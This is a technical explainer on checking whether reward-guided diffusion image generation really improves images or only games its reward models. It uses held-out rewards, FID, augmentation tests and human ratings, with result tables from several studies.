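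With several prompts, it is better to calculate s within each prompt and then average. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the sampler does, and including those differences in s would make the effect of guidance look too small.

A common unit does not mean that every reward should rise equally. Let ρ be the correlation between the target r and a held-out reward h over unguided images, both in units of their standard deviations. If the two are jointly Gaussian, then

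h = ρr + e

where e is independent of r. An exact reward tilt changes the distribution of r and leaves e alone, and so does best-of-N. If the average of r rises by d, the average of h should therefore rise by ρd. With ρ = 0.5, a rise of 2 in the target should bring a rise of 1 in the held-out reward. A rise of only 0.2 would be suspicious even though the held-out reward went up.

Best-of-N gives a similar baseline without the Gaussian assumption. It shows how much a held-out reward rises when choosing the best of N ordinary images raises the target reward by a given amount. The earlier ImageNet comparison applied this idea by dividing each gain in MUSIQ by the gain in LAION score. The baseline covers only modest gains, since best-of-N can't raise the target reward very far.

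### Checking one CLIP model with another

In 2024, Shen and colleagues used a simple version of the check, steering with CLIP-B/16 and scoring the images with CLIP-L/14. B and L stand for base and large, the sizes of the networks, and the numbers give the width in pixels of the square patches into which each network divides an image.

Switching to a second OpenAI CLIP network should expose a pattern that depends on the exact weights or patch grid of CLIP-B/16. It is much less likely to expose a weakness that both networks learned, because OpenAI trained them on the same captioned images with the same objective. The human ratings of *GLIDE* images were already a reason for this concern in 2021.

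A held-out reward can also share the guiding reward's blind spots. In Shen and colleagues' images, none of the five methods they compared could follow prompts with positions such as "left to" or "below", which they describe as a limitation inherent to CLIP. If CLIP-B/16 can't detect whether a dog is to the left of a cat, CLIP-L/14 probably can't either, so the held-out score would miss the mistake even without an adversarial pattern in the image.

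### An audit of 50 pairs of classes

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, applied several held-out measures to a difficult task. The image generator was given an ImageNet class, such as "panda", while the reward, HPSv2, scored the images against a prompt that could name another class, such as "lion", so guidance had to turn one kind of picture into another. The paper tested 50 pairs of classes, with names that ranged from close to distant in CLIP's representation of text.

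For close pairs, guidance often produced a real change. For example, when it steered the panda generator towards a lion, a held-out classifier gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. The results were very different for pairs beyond a certain distance.

| Measure | Distant pairs | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (target) | 0.34 | Almost as high when prompt and class match |
| Probability of the prompted class | About 0.14 from two held-out classifiers | 0.81 for panda to lion |
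| ImageReward | −0.71 | +0.30 when prompt and class match |
| Position in DINOv2's features | Far from both classes | – |

HPSv2 scored these images almost as high as images in which the generator's class matches the prompt, but all the other measures indicated a failure. The same thing happened when PickScore replaced HPSv2 as the target, so the problem isn't specific to one reward.

An ImageReward of −0.71 would mean little by itself, because some classes may get low scores even in good pictures. The comparison with matched pairs is much more informative because it shows that ImageReward dropped by about one point while HPSv2 stayed almost unchanged.

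The average probability of 0.14 is well above the 0.001 expected by chance for a classifier with 1,000 classes, so guidance often did add something of the prompted class. The average could come from a few convincing images among many failures or from many images that weakly resemble the class. A well-drawn hybrid of two animals could also confuse a classifier and lie far from both classes, but it would probably not get such a low ImageReward.

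One likely explanation is that it is hard to move a sample between distant modes. Pandas and lions are both furry animals with similar faces, so a series of small changes can turn one into the other through plausible intermediate images. There may be no such path between very different classes, in which case the gradient raises HPSv2 in other ways.

The paper also tested a remedy that adds a classifier's output to the reward. Giving the classifier more weight preserved the class better but lowered the steering reward, and the paper calls this "a tradeoff, not a fix". Once a classifier is used for steering, it also can't serve as a held-out check.

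The paper treats all four audit signals as proxies rather than ground truth, because they share a CLIP-style pretraining ecosystem, and it describes the work as a case study of one generator. The shared pretraining would be a bigger problem if the held-out measures had agreed with HPSv2, since common blind spots should make them miss a failure, and here they detected one. They could still all score unusual but acceptable pictures poorly, so human ratings would have made the case stronger.

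### Agreement when the prompt matches the class

Potaptchik and colleagues, who developed the generator used in the audit, had found no sign of hacking in a much easier test. They prompted the generator to draw a tabby cat and steered it with a reward for "a high-quality, high-resolution photograph of a tabby cat", using ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 in turn. They then scored the results on all three.

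Steering with any one of the three rewards did not lower the other two. Steering with HPSv2 also gave a higher average PickScore than best-of-1,000 did, and steering with PickScore gave a higher average HPSv2 score. Best-of-1,000 is a strong baseline, since the best of 1,000 draws from a Gaussian lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The researchers calculated it by generating 128,000 images, dividing them into 128 groups of 1,000 and keeping the best of each group.

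Guidance also took much less computation. With one guess of the clean image per step, it needed the equivalent of 1,250 network evaluations per image, while best-of-1,000 needed 251,000.

This agreement may not generalize, for three reasons. First, the test used a single class with a matching prompt, so guidance only had to improve a picture the generator could already make. Second, the researchers rescaled each reward gradient to the length of the model's own update, which kept the reward from overwhelming the model. Third, the strongest agreement was between HPSv2 and PickScore, which are closely related.

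The agreement for cats is therefore compatible with the disagreement for distant classes. The distant classes were a harder task, and the audit also used classifiers and DINOv2, which have less in common with the target.

### How far a gain carries over to related rewards

An adversarial image transfers if it fools a second network as well as the one it was optimized for. Images optimized for HPSv2 are obvious candidates for transfer to PickScore. Zhang and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 give an indirect measure of transfer. The table shows the gain in each held-out reward divided by the gain in HPSv2.

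| Method | HPSv2 gain | PickScore gain per HPSv2 point | ImageReward gain per HPSv2 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.138 |
| DNO | 10.2 | 0.15 | 0.056 |
| Trajectory optimization with stabilizer | 17.3 | 0.16 | 0.040 |
| Trajectory optimization without stabilizer | 21.0 | 0.13 | −0.003 |

PickScore rose at nearly the same rate in the first three rows, whether the method selected among ordinary images or optimized strongly. Even without the stabilizer, when the published example was visibly noisy, PickScore still rose at about 80% of its best-of-10 rate. The rate for ImageReward, which isn't built on CLIP, fell steadily and ended just below zero.

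The larger Stable Diffusion 3 shows the same pattern. Trajectory optimization with the stabilizer raised HPSv2 about six times as much as best-of-10 did and PickScore about five times as much, but raised ImageReward by only 12% more.

The two networks' scores may agree because the networks share errors or because the images really improved, and these figures don't distinguish between the two. A falling rate for ImageReward can also be harmless, because a measure of prompt matching has little left to reward once a picture contains everything in the prompt. The human ratings did improve with the stabilizer, but a held-out reward that rises almost as fast for noisy images as for ordinary good ones can't be used to distinguish them.

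Null-TTA's experiments support the same conclusion with the roles reversed, using PickScore as the target and holding out HPSv2. DAS, one of the methods compared, resamples a group of partly denoised images. The table gives each method's change from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Change in PickScore (target) | Change in HPSv2 | Change in aesthetic score | Change in ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
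| DNO | +0.071 | +0.011 | −0.157 | +0.057 |
| DAS | +0.040 | +0.010 | +0.150 | +0.532 |
| Null-TTA | +0.097 | +0.015 | +0.199 | +0.607 |

HPSv2 rose by 0.010 to 0.015 under every method, so it hardly distinguished them. ImageReward rose by 0.61 with Null-TTA but only 0.06 with DNO, and DNO also lowered the aesthetic score. Someone who checked PickScore only against HPSv2 would have missed this difference.

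Null-TTA had the largest gain in every column, so a high PickScore doesn't require lower scores on the other rewards. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales attribute this to adjusting the text representation, where most changes alter the meaning. Changes to the noise can add patterns that mean nothing to a person. DATE, which also adjusts a text representation, had improved held-out measures too.

Gains on one reward don't necessarily transfer to another reward built on the same model. When Zhang and colleagues made CLIPScore the target, HPSv2 and PickScore barely changed, even though all three use CLIP. Similar training on human choices may link HPSv2 and PickScore more closely than their shared origin in CLIP does.

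Adding more related rewards does little to solve the problem. Suppose that k held-out rewards each have an error with standard deviation s, and that any two errors have correlation c. The error of their average has variance

s²·(c + (1 − c)/k)

With four independent rewards, the standard deviation falls to half of s. If c = 0.8, it falls only to 0.92s, and adding more such rewards can't reduce it below 0.89s. One reward with different errors therefore helps more than several similar ones. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which combines several rewards to reduce hacking, also found that the correlation between the rewards' errors is a key factor.

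### Better on every proxy, worse in fact

Even rewards with unrelated errors can all give the wrong image a higher score. Sargood and colleagues prove that one candidate can score higher than another on every available proxy and still be worse by the true standard, which they call the oracle. The best candidate by the oracle may not be among those that score best on the proxies.

The earlier saturation example, in which quality is x − x²/4, shows how this happens. Suppose the held-out rewards all rise with saturation, but at different rates. When guidance moves an image from x = 2 to x = 4, every reward rises while quality falls from 1 to 0, so the sweep would show no turning point.

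A better combination of the rewards might help, because it need not treat a higher score as better everywhere. But Sargood and colleagues also derive a limit on what any combination can do. Let R* be the true reward and μ its average among images with the same proxy scores. Then

Var(R*) = Var(μ) + v̄

where v̄ is the average variance of R* that remains once all the proxy scores are known. No combination of the proxies can predict R* with a mean squared error below v̄. If the best possible combination has a correlation of 0.8 with human judgement, 36% of the variance in human judgement is out of its reach. Only a measure with new information can reduce that share.

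Their method, MARTINI, learns a combination of proxy rewards from a small set of images with known true scores. They tested it on ImageNet with HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP as proxies and a vision-language reward model, Skywork-VL-Reward, as the oracle. For each class-prompt pair, 32 scored images were enough to fit a combination. The table shows the gap between the average oracle score after steering and the average under the exact tilt towards the oracle, over seven pairs.

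| Reward used for steering | Gap in oracle score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.51 |
| Best single proxy | 2.57 |
| All four with equal weights | 2.73 |
| MARTINI's learned combination | 1.27 |

The equal-weight average did slightly worse than the best single proxy, so averaging several rewards isn't automatically safer. A small amount of feedback about the true standard helped much more. The oracle is itself a network, so the result shows only that the proxies can be calibrated to another model, and they may still not match people's judgments.

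The same idea could improve a held-out check. A researcher could ask people to rate some images and test how well each held-out reward predicts the ratings. The images should include strongly guided ones because MARTINI's feedback comes from unguided samples, and a combination of rewards fitted to those samples could miss the fall in quality at high saturation, as the single reward did.

### When a lower held-out score reflects a trade-off

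A fall in a held-out reward doesn't always indicate hacking, because some goals conflict. When Kim, Gouk and Hospedales used small JPEG file size as a target, every held-out reward fell.

| Method | File size (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 81.5 kB | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.236 | 0.338 |
| DNO | 30.1 kB | 0.190 | 0.236 | 3.988 | −1.541 |
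| Null-TTA | 33.7 kB | 0.204 | 0.253 | 4.649 | −0.893 |

File size is an exact measurement, so there are no errors in a reward network to exploit. Detailed images take more space, so a very small file requires a plainer image, and some fall in ImageReward is unavoidable. But Null-TTA achieved 93% of DNO's reduction in file size with a much smaller fall in ImageReward, which suggests that DNO's ImageReward fell more than this target required.

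Comparing methods at a similar target score thus helps separate a real trade-off from avoidable damage. Null-TTA's tests with different penalties give a clearer example. The target, HPSv2, varied only from 0.337 to 0.346 across five settings, while ImageReward ranged from 0.303 to 0.787. The lowest ImageReward, below the unmodified model's 0.332, came from weakening the penalty on changes to the empty-prompt vector. The other settings reached about the same HPSv2 with a much higher ImageReward, so a high HPSv2 didn't force ImageReward down.

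Two held-out rewards can also both fall while people like the images more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, annotators rated the ReNeg images above the unmodified model's, even though the ReNeg images had a lower CLIPScore and a lower VQAScore (66.7 against 70.4). The ratings covered appearance as well as faithfulness to the prompt, so better looks may have outweighed a slightly worse match.

### Checks that don't use another reward

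FID and precision compare generated images with real ones, so they are better at detecting off-manifold images than adversarial images that look ordinary. This is probably why precision alone did not reveal the inflated scores in the earlier ImageNet comparison.

Shen and colleagues' tests on faces show how the FID can add information. They guided a diffusion model to match given sketches and measured both the mismatch with the sketch and the FID.

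| Method | Mismatch with sketch (target) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Universal guidance | 52.2 | 47.2 |
| FreeDoM | 34.2 | 52.2 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 30.4 | 41.3 |

FreeDoM matched the sketches much better than universal guidance, but its faces were less realistic by FID. Shen and colleagues' method improved both measures, so a closer match did not require less realistic faces. Distance measures like FID can still penalize a change the user asked for, such as turning every picture blue.

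The right baseline for guided images is the same model's unguided images. In Karczewski and colleagues' tests, even unguided images had much lower precision than held-out photographs, so someone comparing guided images directly with photographs would have mistaken the model's existing errors for effects of guidance.

**Random augmentation.** The altered copies that Shen and colleagues used to smooth the gradient could also help detect adversarial patterns. One would score a finished image and many altered copies of it, then measure how far the copies' average score falls below the original's. If the drop is much larger than for unguided images, the high score probably depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. Kim and Sim's measure of sharpness relies on a similar idea.

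This test can reveal only fragile scores. If an image is missing a welder and the reward doesn't measure whether one is present, copies shifted by a few pixels will all get similar scores. Shen and colleagues left augmentation out when they steered human motion, because the loss there was a simple formula and not a network. Images from a sampler that already uses augmentation will also tend to pass the test, since the sampler has in effect optimized them to do so.

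A vision-language model used as a judge can answer specific questions, such as whether the picture contains a fly or whether the sign is legible, so it is better at finding missing content than a reward that gives one overall number. Its answers depend on how the question is worded, as the comparison of GPT-4o's verdicts on DNO suggested. Many vision-language models also contain an image network with CLIP-style pretraining, so they aren't fully independent of the usual rewards.

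Human ratings are the standard that the other checks are meant to approximate, and they sometimes differ from held-out rewards. In a blind study with 16 participants and 800 evaluations, Kim, Gouk and Hospedales asked which of three methods gave the best image.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Null-TTA | 42.2% | 1.81 |
| DNO | 30.9% | 2.04 |
| DAS | 26.9% | 2.15 |

The held-out rewards had correctly ranked Null-TTA first. DAS had more than twice DNO's ImageReward in the PickScore tests and a higher aesthetic score, but people did not prefer it to DNO. The difference in preference was too small to conclude that DNO is better. Still, the result shows that people may not notice a large lead on two held-out rewards. The unmodified model was not among the choices, so the study can't show whether any of the methods improved on it.

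Small studies can detect only large effects. If people truly prefer the guided image 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true preference is 55%, it needs nearly 800. Repeated answers from the same few people give less information than the same number of independent answers. The comparison of MIRA with DNO used 100 volunteers, which is unusual in this literature, where two annotators and 50 images are more typical.

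### What agreement and disagreement justify

Agreement between the held-out reward and the target reward is stronger evidence of real improvement when the held-out reward would have been more likely to fall on a hacked image. Suppose half of the images with a raised target reward are hacked, and the held-out reward falls for 10% of the images that really improved. The table compares a held-out reward whose errors are mostly independent of the target's with one that shares many of the target's weaknesses. These rates are invented for illustration.

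| Share of hacked images for which the held-out reward falls | Chance of hacking if it doesn't fall | Chance of hacking if it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (independent check) | 10% | 90% |
| 30% (related check) | 44% | 75% |

When the related check agrees, the chance of hacking falls only from 50% to 44%, so a rise in PickScore is weak evidence that HPSv2 has not been hacked. Disagreement is still informative, because a related reward is less likely to fall when the target rises. The low ImageReward in the 50-pair audit is therefore stronger evidence than the agreement between HPSv2 and PickScore in the tabby-cat test.

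If rewards with different foundations all increase, the images probably improved in the respects those rewards measure, over the range of guidance tested. The images may still have faults that none of the rewards measures, such as two objects in the wrong positions or too little variety between images.

Disagreement between the target and held-out rewards shows that the gain in the target did not carry over, but not why. If the images have also moved away from the model's ordinary samples in DINOv2's features, guidance has probably pushed them off the manifold. If they haven't, the cause may be an adversarial pattern, missing content or a real conflict between goals. If small random changes to the images lower their target score, that would suggest an adversarial pattern. A real conflict would be less likely if another method reached the same target score without lowering the held-out rewards.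 Missing content is usually easiest to find by comparing the guided and unguided images side by side.
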